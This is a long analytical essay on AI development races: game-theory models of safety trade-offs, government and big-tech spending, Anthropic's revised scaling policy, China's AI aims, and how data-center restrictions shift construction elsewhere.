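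This complicates the case for supplier restraint. Export controls that keep a rival far behind may discourage it from competing, but controls that leave it just short of the frontier could lead it to take the greatest risks. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to manage the gap for this reason. They suggest that reducing hostility, which never increases the risk in their model, may work better.

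*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the follower's behavior. People repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round.

In this game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe round moves a player forward 1 step and an unsafe round 1.5, and the game lasts nine rounds on average. A player who is one step behind a safe opponent therefore needs two unsafe rounds to draw level. An unsafe round raises the risk of a setback only for the player who plays it, as in the older model in *To regulate or not* (2019). A real disaster could harm everyone, but Stafford and colleagues get similar results whether the risk is individual or shared. The behavior of people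 playing for a small prize is still weak evidence of how governments would act.

### Several winners

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team wins the whole race, but several AI companies could share a market for years. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two safe teams finish together and split the prize, and a team that ignores safety may lose customers who find out. Askell and colleagues add that a team in second place can benefit by learning from the leader's research and mistakes.

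In the original model, this amounts to a lower e. At e = 0.2, even a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.5. The effect of a small lead is therefore much weaker, and it disappears once the lead is as large as e.

Askell and colleagues expect companies to keep hurrying even in a race with no finish line, especially when they are close together.

### Safety that doesn't slow a team down

Some precautions benefit a company by making its product more reliable or by preventing accidents that lead to lawsuits. Askell and colleagues think such incentives keep drug companies, which also gain from being early, from racing to the bottom on safety, because regulation, liability and customers make carelessness expensive for all of them.

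Suppose that, unlike in the original model, the first 0.5 of safety does not slow development. The follower then gains nothing by going below 0.5, so a leader that is ahead by 0.1 can keep its safety at 0.6 or higher without falling behind. In the original model, it could keep only 0.125 at an enmity of 0.8. A small lead is therefore no longer disastrous, though a larger one still helps, since a lead of 0.4 would allow 0.9. Rules that bind every competitor would have the same effect.

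Better safety research can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where enmity is fairly low, each deployment of a country's most powerful version carries some risk of disaster. Neither country deploys that version before the technology is fully safe if the risk is above about 20%, but both always do if it is below 17%. Research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements would lower the danger again.

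### Races that last for years

A developer in a long race can watch its rivals and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Several AI executives endorsed such a slowdown in September 2026. In the paper's model, safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

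The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate of disaster the firms face if they race. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of this hazard. The figures below use the profit assumptions from their examples and aren't estimates for real companies.

| Speed of safety progress | Hazard at which firms only race | Hazard at which they may race or pace | Hazard at which constant racing is no longer stable |
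|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of firms' top speed | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 90% of firms' top speed | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

"Pacing" means that the firms advance no faster than safety knowledge does. In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither wants an agreement to pace. The firms are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, although the public might bear most of the harm.

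The middle range is a coordination game. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profit. This small loss is enough to make the leader race.

Repeated play also changes the effect of a small lead. In the pacing outcome, a leader that isn't too far beyond the safety threshold stops and lets its rival catch up, then the two advance together. Two equal rivals can therefore be safe, whereas equal teams in the original model take no precautions.

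Secrecy also becomes harmful, because a firm can't respond to progress it doesn't see. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 and safety progresses at half the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then implies that pacing holds as long as firms can hide new capabilities for no more than 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. Openness can therefore make restraint possible when rivals have time to react, although it is dangerous in a single contest between close rivals.

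This hope depends on the race lasting long enough. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single contest, where the threat of retaliation matters less.

Fudenberg and Koh also fix the speed of safety progress in advance, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Neither model can show what happens if a leader uses its lead to do more safety research, which is one of the main reasons to want a lead.

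### Disagreement about the risk

In the original model, everyone knows how dangerous each choice is. If the follower instead underestimates the risk of disaster by a fifth, it is more willing to cut precautions and overtake the leader. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, this lowers the highest safety level the leader can maintain from 0.8 to 0.55, even if the leader's own estimate of the risk is correct.

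This effect is limited because the follower can't go below zero safety. However hostile or overconfident its rival is, the leader can always maintain a safety level equal to its lead, Δ, without falling behind. A lead of 0.4 therefore still allows a safety level of 0.4, but a lead of 0.1 allows almost none.

Sharing evidence about the danger should therefore help, especially if the follower is the one underestimating it. Sharing technical knowledge has a less certain effect, because it can also make a risky system seem safe enough to deploy. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

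## Evidence that governments and companies build because rivals do

If a government or company builds because of a rival, its spending should rise after the rival acts, and its officials should name the rival as their reason. It might also loosen safety commitments that competitors don't share, or build more than its customers will pay for. None of these signs is proof, because officials can name a rival to win support for something they already wanted. The evidence is fairly clear for competition between American AI companies, but much weaker for a race between the United States and China, especially on the Chinese side.

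### What governments announced

| Date | Announcement | Rival named | Earlier plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate, $500 billion over four years for OpenAI's data centers | China, by President Trump | First site already under construction |
| February 2025 | €109 billion of investment in France | United States | Unclear |
| February 2025 | €200 billion for AI in the EU, including gigafactories | United States and China | Smaller "AI factories" chosen in 2024 |
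| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | China | Deregulation began in January 2025 |
| August 2025 | China's "AI Plus" policy | None by name | Similar to "Internet Plus" of 2015 |
| March 2026 | China's 15th Five-Year Plan | None by name | Regular five-year cycle |
| November 2026 | Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad | China | None known |

Companies had already started on Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, when Trump announced the project. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the site's first phase took thirteen months to get power. Abilene was running about 100,000 chips by December 2025, eleven months after the announcement. The announcement therefore can't have been the reason for building Abilene, though it may have helped to raise money for later sites.

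Three weeks after Stargate was announced, President Emmanuel Macron told an AI summit in Paris that the €109 billion in investment was France's equivalent of the American project. He was openly comparing France with another country, though an ally. Investors could hardly have arranged projects of that size in three weeks, so Stargate probably affected how Macron presented the total more than whether the projects existed.

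The White House was the most explicit about racing. Asia Times reports that the first line of its AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that the plan then compares this race to the space race. Ford (2025) describes the contest as one with China in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Democrats have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he said that America, not China, must lead the development of AI.

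However, officials can also cite a rival to justify a decision they have already made. Trump's first decision on AI was to revoke Biden's executive order on the day he took office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many American investors and officials, that same day, so the model could hardly have caused the decision. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, nevertheless said R1 showed that Trump had been right.

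American policy on chips doesn't fit a sprint to superintelligence either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing H200 sales to China. Some officials think of the race differently and see selling chips abroad as a way to win it. Sacks said that winning means the world "runs on the American technology stack", and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that we are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

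### Whether companies spend because of each other

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the growth since then has gone into AI data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the four companies' forecasts of their 2026 spending at three points in the year.

| Forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | January | July | October |
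|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

All four companies raised their plans within six months, which could be because they were competing or because they faced the same demand and prices. On April 29, they published their quarterly results within two minutes of each other, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their budgets that day, and neither could have been responding to the other's increase. Meta raised its budget partly because components had become more expensive. The companies may still have been reacting to each other's plans from earlier quarters, but the forecasts alone can't show it.

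Executives mostly say they build to meet customer demand, and there is a lot of evidence for this. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was 63% higher than a year earlier, and Microsoft's AI products were earning $37 billion a year, more than double the previous figure, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Google Cloud also had more than $460 billion in unfulfilled contracts, equal to almost six years of revenue at its rate of $20 billion a quarter.

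Supply is also short. Microsoft cut its forecast in October because other companies delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory to worsen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with enough power to plug in a GPU will find demand, "whatever the power costs".

Whether this demand justifies so much construction depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment, which it expects to use for about six years, and 35% to data centers, which last between 7 and 40 years. If the data centers last 20 years on average, a full year of spending at this rate adds the following to Google's annual costs:

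4 × (0.65 × 51.4 ÷ 6 + 0.35 × 51.4 ÷ 20) ≈ $26 billion

Google Cloud's 63% growth added about $31 billion to its annual revenue. That covers the cost of the equipment but leaves only $5 billion for electricity, staff and profit. If the servers last four years, as in the Carnegie model, the annual cost rises to $37 billion, more than the new revenue. The comparison is rough because Google also uses its chips for search and advertising, and the revenue growth comes from an earlier quarter than the spending. Still, Google seems to be spending close to the limit of what its current growth can support.

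The companies are also running short of cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past year, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter, though a European fine and an inventory of chips for sale explain part of Google's shortfall. The four and Oracle together sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in.

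Meta's spending is the hardest of the four to explain by customer demand, because Meta has no cloud business renting its chips to others. Its advertising revenue is growing quickly and AI may be helping, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in April that Meta didn't have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would grow. Investors sold Meta's shares after its April results, and the company has since raised the lower end of its forecast twice. Lee Sustar, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thinks the companies keep making these bets because the payoff from leading in AI seems so high.

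Demand and rivalry are also hard to separate because some of the biggest customers are competing with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent so much computing power partly to stay ahead of each other. For Amazon, which has invested in both, their orders are ordinary customer demand. If the two competed less fiercely, Amazon would probably have fewer orders.

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba's main plan, from February 2025, was to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon spent more than four times that in just the third quarter of 2026. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. American companies passed Chinese spending long ago, so they aren't trying to match it. Export controls limit what Chinese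 companies can buy, so these figures don't measure how much they want to compete.

### Anthropic's change to its safety policy

Anthropic has said that competition was a reason it weakened a safety commitment. The company had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. It dropped the promise in February 2026.

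Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

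Anthropic still promises to delay some models, but only "highly capable" ones, which could do or greatly speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards match theirs.

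Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. This is the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the old promise was always conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the exception for competitors through the policy's versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, competitors became a central part of the policy. The exception widened as the industry became more competitive, which is what one would expect if competition was the cause.

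Competition wasn't Anthropic's only reason for rewriting its policy. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security against theft by foreign governments, instead of promising it alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says the existing protections took great effort and the highest standard isn't yet possible for anyone. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could have forced a pause. A company that wanted to avoid the security work or a pause might have blamed its competitors even if they weren't the reason.

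Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy in anticipation of a race. It kept its current safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old policy, but they worry about how the change will affect other companies. Eleven of them have adopted similar frameworks and could use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own.

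### Who benefits from talk of a race with China

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a race with China to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a conclusion quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He does describe a race to AGI among companies, most of them American, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

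Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, lists people and companies that have gained from the story of an AI race with China. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which had military contracts, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war." The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments to the White House on the Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

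Companies seem to talk differently to investors. Fitzgerald found that Amazon and Google never mentioned superintelligence when they presented their October results. The contrast is only suggestive, because other companies lobbied hardest about China. But if fear of China were the main reason for spending hundreds of billions of dollars, companies would probably tell shareholders more about it.

People who profit from a claim may still be right, and the companies disagree about what follows from this one. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips to keep China behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling chips to the world. Each company presents its position as a way to compete with China, and each position suits the company's business or its view of the risks. Their interests are therefore better evidence of why they repeat the claim than of whether it is true.

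Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a different criticism in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that nobody can win such a race, because it has no finish line and rivals copy new methods so quickly that any lead is temporary. This is a good reason not to race, but their own examples suggest that some American officials are racing anyway. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for instance, has said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means AI that doesn't do what people want.

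### What China appears to want

China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. According to Transformer, the AI Plus policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aims are to spread AI through industry, support the economy and cope with demographic change. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the government's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party still asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

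The Chinese government's actions fit this description. It hasn't concentrated the country's chips in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. It also held back most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved, though they would have helped Chinese companies train larger models. A government rushing to reach superintelligence would more likely have taken them.

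One reply to this argument is that published plans wouldn't reveal a secret program. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't seem to be racing in public. Another is that China has wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017, when it set 2030 as its target. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" toward it, a cautious phrase that still gives the government room to do more.

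China's current strategy may also depend on its shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on larger models wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, who have less money and fewer advanced chips. If those shortages eased, Chinese developers might behave more like American companies. The H200 case is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because Beijing may have refused the chips to build up its own industry for a longer contest.

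On balance, China seems to be competing more for industrial strength and technological independence than for the first superintelligence. China and the United States can still be rivals, since both want other countries to use their technology. But that rivalry gives a government much less reason to skip safety tests than the belief that whoever comes second loses everything would.

American talk of a race could also help start one. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive steps as a threat and responds with more of its own. A small sign of this came at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, soon after the Action Plan appeared, when a Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China. The state-controlled Bank of China had announced 1 trillion yuan of AI investment in the same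 month as Stargate, though the two plans may have been unrelated. The evidence would be much stronger if Beijing began moving the country's best chips from many companies into one national project.

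## Whether restraint in one place moves construction to another

When a town or country refuses a data center, the company may build it somewhere else. Opponents of restrictions often assume this always happens. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI data centers, but Singapore's pause on new sites and the American restrictions of 2026 give some idea of how much construction moves and how far.

### The leakage rate

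Climate economists have studied a similar problem, called carbon leakage, for decades. If one country puts a price on carbon emissions, factories may move to a country that doesn't, and some of the emissions move with them. The Swiss consultancy INFRAS has applied the idea to AI data centers and describes two forms. In the short term, companies can shift computing work between existing sites, and in the longer term they can build new sites elsewhere. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses the term "AI leakage" for the relocation of companies to avoid paying for the right to compute.

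For construction, the rate can be defined as:

leakage rate = capacity built elsewhere because of the restriction ÷ capacity not built at home

Suppose a country refuses 1,000 MW of data centers and 600 MW appears elsewhere as a result. The leakage rate is 60%, and the world ends up with 400 MW less. If the replacement sites open 18 months later than the original sites would have, they provide 600 × 3.5 = 2,100 megawatt-years in the first five years, while the original sites would have provided 5,000. The loss over that period is 58%, compared with 40% if there were no delay.

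The rate also depends on whether it is measured for a state or for the whole country. Suppose an American state refused the 1,000 MW, and 500 MW went to other states and 100 MW went abroad. The state's leakage rate is 60%. But the United States lost only 500 MW, of which 100 MW was built in other countries, so the national rate is 20%. Many projects can therefore leave a state without many going abroad.

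### What makes leakage high or low

Supply and demand give a rough idea of what determines the rate, although this is simple reasoning and not a published estimate. Suppose a restriction leaves some chips without a buyer, so their price falls. For each 1% fall in price, buyers elsewhere take b thousand more chips and chipmakers produce s thousand fewer. Then:

leakage rate = b ÷ (b + s)

If b is 3 and s is 2, the rate is 60%. If factories are already at full capacity and customers are waiting, chipmakers won't cut production, so s is close to zero and nearly all the chips go elsewhere. Nvidia seems to be in this position, since it expects other customers to take the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent.

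If other places have no power or sites to spare, b is close to zero and leakage is low. Qu and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15% of the world's data center capacity will still be waiting for a grid connection in 2030, even if companies use every energy measure in the model. American export licensing also reduces b, because a foreign company with an empty building and plenty of electricity may not be allowed to buy the chips.

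Both conditions can change over several years. Chipmakers can cancel planned factories if orders fall, which lowers leakage. Other countries can build power lines and win licenses, which raises it. The leakage rate could therefore be very different after ten years than after one.

The length of a restriction also affects whether companies move. Because delay is so expensive, a company that would lose a year by starting again elsewhere should wait out a six-month pause. It is more likely to move if the pause lasts for years or has no announced end.

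Governments can try to reduce leakage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that they coordinate their data center taxes. It also suggests taxing the use of AI, because customers are harder to relocate than computers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes giving companies their computing allowances for free, so they have less reason to leave. Neither approach helps a town that wants to refuse a data center when the next town wants to host it.

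### Singapore and Johor

Singapore is the best-known case. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their energy use, without formally announcing it. According to BeBeez, companies found out when they could no longer get permits, and the government acknowledged the pause only in late 2020. It approved no new projects until 2022.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had 10 MW of data center capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By February 2024 the total was more than 1,500 MW, according to the market research firm DC Byte (2024). Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report* gives a later estimate of more than 1,800 MW, plus 285 MW on the Indonesian island of Batam.

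Calculating a leakage rate from this requires an estimate of how much Singapore would have built. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* cites a report that Singapore added 768 MW between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 MW a year. At that rate, it would have added 450 MW in three years. Johor's 1,500 MW is more than three times as much, so on a naive count the leakage rate is over 300%.

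That count is far too high. DC Byte's figure includes sites under construction and sites at an early stage of planning, some of which companies may never build. Suppose they build half of the 1,500 MW, and Singapore's pause was responsible for a third of that:

(1,500 × 0.5 × 0.33) ÷ 450 ≈ 55%

If the pause caused two-thirds, the rate is about 110%. The rate can exceed 100% because the first displaced companies can bring contractors, cables and power lines that then attract others.

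Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Johor has much more land than Singapore, cheaper power, and a land connection that makes it easy to serve customers in the city, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). Singapore had about 1,000 MW in 2021, a lot for a small island, and would eventually have run short of space and electricity. But the timing suggests that the pause mattered, because Johor had those advantages before 2019 and almost no data centers.

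Johor's later growth has less to do with Singapore's pause. The large site there that serves ByteDance would draw roughly 450 MW if it used as much power per unit of computing as New Carlisle. Coincidentally, Singapore probably turned away about that much in three years. The site's demand comes from the AI boom and American export controls, and Johor might have attracted it even if Singapore had never paused approvals.

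Singapore also lost less than the comparison suggests. It ended the pause in 2022 and in May 2024 announced plans for at least 300 MW of additional data centre capacity, according to Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity* (2024). That is about two years of construction at the old rate.

AI data centers may not move in the same way. Singapore's 768 MW was spread over 14 facilities, an average of 55 MW each, and many places can power a building of that size. A 1,000 MW site needs as much electricity as 18 of them, which far fewer places can supply. But an AI company doesn't have to build near Singapore. Qu and colleagues find that if users need an answer in 50 milliseconds instead of 100, only about 3% more of the delayed capacity has no alternative site. Refused AI projects could therefore spread over a whole continent, where nobody would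 recognize them as leakage.

### Dublin and the Netherlands

Ireland and the Netherlands have also restricted data centers, but it is much harder to tell where the refused projects went.

From late 2021, Ireland's grid operator offered almost no new connections to data centers around Dublin, and it expected the capacity shortage to last until about 2028. Sites that already had contracts continued to grow. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the national statistics office. In December 2025 the energy regulator revised the policy to let new data centers connect if they provide enough of their own generation or storage to match their demand.

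This condition may be less of an obstacle for AI companies than for older data centers, because many AI companies already install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid. It also lets companies build at extra cost where they would otherwise be refused, which should reduce leakage.

In February 2022, the Dutch government stopped issuing permits for data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 MW. It later allowed them only in two northern areas that already had some. Companies can still build smaller data centers elsewhere in the country, but these suit inference better than large training runs.

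*Data center diaspora*, by Sunnucks, cites a report by the consulting firm Kearney that describes European demand shifting toward Hungary, Greece, Portugal and Scandinavia. The Kearney report attributes slower growth in Germany, France and the United Kingdom to political opposition and concerns about power. This is consistent with leakage within Europe, but the Nordic countries' cheap electricity and cool climate would have attracted AI data centers anyway. Any leakage rate for Dublin and the Netherlands would be a guess without an estimate of what they would otherwise have built.

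### American restrictions in 2026

American states and towns have restricted data centers much more in 2026 than before. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July, stopping state permits for new hyperscale sites for up to a year. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the state had not attracted the largest sites, so the moratorium had little construction to displace.

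Maine's legislature passed a pause on permits for data centers of 20 MW or more, but the governor vetoed it. At least 21 Maine municipalities have their own restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

Texas matters much more. On August 3 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid and ordered an audit of their power use, environmental effects and tax breaks. He later suspended air permits for them. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, who takes office on January 19, 2027. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* reports that she has promised to block all approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents.

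Hinojosa's proposed freeze on new data-center permits may not affect much construction at first. Texas has about 25 GW of data centers under construction and another 4.6 GW with permits, according to figures from the research firm Modo Energy cited in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*. Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. The freeze could still affect about 90 GW of projects at an earlier stage, but it could be over within a few months because the legislative session ends in May.

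Most of those 90 GW would probably not have been built even without the freeze. Europe 2031 estimates that the whole world had a third as much AI capacity at the start of 2026. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, and the Texas grid operator had 474 GW of requests when Abbott announced his pause, about five times the state's peak demand. Counting every refused request as lost construction would overstate the effect of the freeze and understate the leakage rate.

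On November 3, local voters in ten states also decided 41 data center measures, favoring limits or new requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). By November 20, Ballotpedia had counted 54 such measures decided during the year, and voters had favored limits in 53, IBTimes UK reports. Ohio had the most measures of any state.

These results are less sweeping than they look. Many measures apply only above a threshold, typically 25 MW, and some last only a few months. State law often protects projects that already have approval. A few of the questions were only advisory, according to Exame's *Eleitores dos EUA aprovam restrições a data centers nas eleições* (2026). Still, a 25 MW limit excludes any large AI site. The one in New Carlisle, for example, has 44 times that capacity.

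Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to pause data center construction nationwide, according to Bisnow. A national pause would be the clearest test of whether restraint moves construction to other countries, because companies couldn't avoid it by moving to another state.

### What supporters want

Most supporters of local limits worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Capital B that voters brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Activists also object that companies tend to build in Black and Latino communities that already have a lot of industry. Hinojosa wants developers to pay for the power infrastructure they need, protect local water and stop using confidentiality agreements to keep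 their plans secret.

Restraint can achieve these aims despite leakage. If a data center moves to another county, the first town avoids its noise and water use, even at 100% leakage. The effect on electricity bills depends on where it moves. Texas has a largely separate grid, so projects that leave the state reduce the pressure on its power supply. Ohio and West Virginia buy power in the same wholesale market, so a project that moves from one to the other can still raise prices in both.

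Supporters who want to slow AI itself have more reason to worry about construction moving elsewhere. Sanders has argued for a pause so that democracy can catch up with the technology. If most of the chips then go to other places, the pause would delay AI development somewhat but only slightly reduce the computing power available for it.

*The Data Center Moratorium Is Self-Defeating Policy*, by the AI infrastructure company Introl, makes this objection to Sanders. It argues that demand for computing exists whatever the United States does, so the computation will happen somewhere. This assumes a leakage rate close to 100%, which is plausible only while chips are the main shortage and other hosts have power and licenses. Introl's forecast that the world will need 50 exaflops by 2028 doesn't support this argument, since Chinese officials had already counted 788 exaflops in China alone by June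 2025.

### Whether projects would go to China or the Gulf

China is one of the least likely places for projects refused in the United States to go, because it is short of chips rather than buildings, and American companies can't send it their best chips. Trump and many technology companies say that American restrictions would help China gain on the United States. China would gain in relative terms if the United States built less, but that isn't leakage, because it would happen even if none of the refused projects were built elsewhere.

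One indirect route is through Southeast Asia. If American sites stop accepting new chips, Nvidia has more to sell to data centers there, which could rent them to Chinese customers. The November export rule now restricts this above about 750 H100s, so how much capacity moves this way depends on how well the United States enforces the rule.

The Gulf is a more serious candidate. Large American companies can get chips and grid connections fairly easily in the UAE. But the 2.2 GW of data centers under construction across the Middle East is less than a tenth of what companies are building in Texas. The Gulf could take a few large projects within the next two or three years, but it couldn't replace Texas. The risk of further Iranian attacks also makes the Gulf less attractive.

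Data centers can also meet opposition in the countries they might move to. Canada has land, energy and a cool climate, and its government wants data centers. Yet Oakville in Ontario and Rocky View County in Alberta have imposed one-year moratoriums, and the premier of Manitoba vetoed a project near Winnipeg, according to NDTV Profit's *Carney's Push To Build Canadian Data Centers Is Running Into Backlash* (2026). In a national poll, 68% said they would oppose a large AI data center near their home. If the same objections spread from country to country, companies will have fewer places to move to and leakage will fall.

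### Where refused projects have gone so far

The clearest relocation on record covered only a short distance. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against advancing a data center on city land. In June the federal government approved the Townsite Data Center on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes this case and argues that projects are moving to places that can't refuse them. West Virginia, for example, exempts certain data centers from all county and municipal rules.

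The leakage rate was 100% for the city and zero for the country. Analysts expect other projects to move too. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told CNA before the election that developers would probably steer projects away from Ohio rather than abandon them. Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant quoted by Sunnucks, expects projects to move to friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power before they go abroad. Some developers are also considering expanding their existing campuses, which avoids a new local fight.

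Evidence that projects are leaving the United States is weak. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data center plan in Malaysia the day after the midterm elections, but no company could have arranged an investment of that size overnight. Anthropic says in its stock market listing documents that it is looking for data centers worldwide to reduce its dependence on the United States. That could reflect concern about local opposition, but a company might spread its sites for many other reasons. Google's plan for Finland is stronger evidence if Trump is right that American permits were the reason, though Google would have wanted some capacity near its European customers anyway.

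Some projects seem to have been dropped rather than moved. Companies canceled at least $260 billion of American data center investment in 2026 amid local opposition, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about 8 GW. The figure doesn't show that opposition caused the cancellations, and a company may have canceled one site after choosing another.

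Total American data center capacity under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, according to figures that CNA obtained from the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield. That growth came before the Texas pause and the November votes, so it is weak evidence of their effects. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned American data centers. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, so any large effect should appear in 2028 or later.

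For now, leakage from American restrictions is probably high between towns, somewhat lower between states, and low to other countries. Leakage abroad could rise quickly under a national moratorium lasting several years, because companies would have no domestic alternative and foreign hosts would have time to build. The threatened tax on overseas data centers would counter this by making it more expensive to leave.

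## How quickly followers match the leader with less computing power

AI capability spreads between countries much faster than AI hardware does. A chip can only be in one place, and a large data center takes years to build, but any number of developers can use a method once they know it. American companies developed every frontier model from 2023 on, yet Chinese models trailed them by only seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

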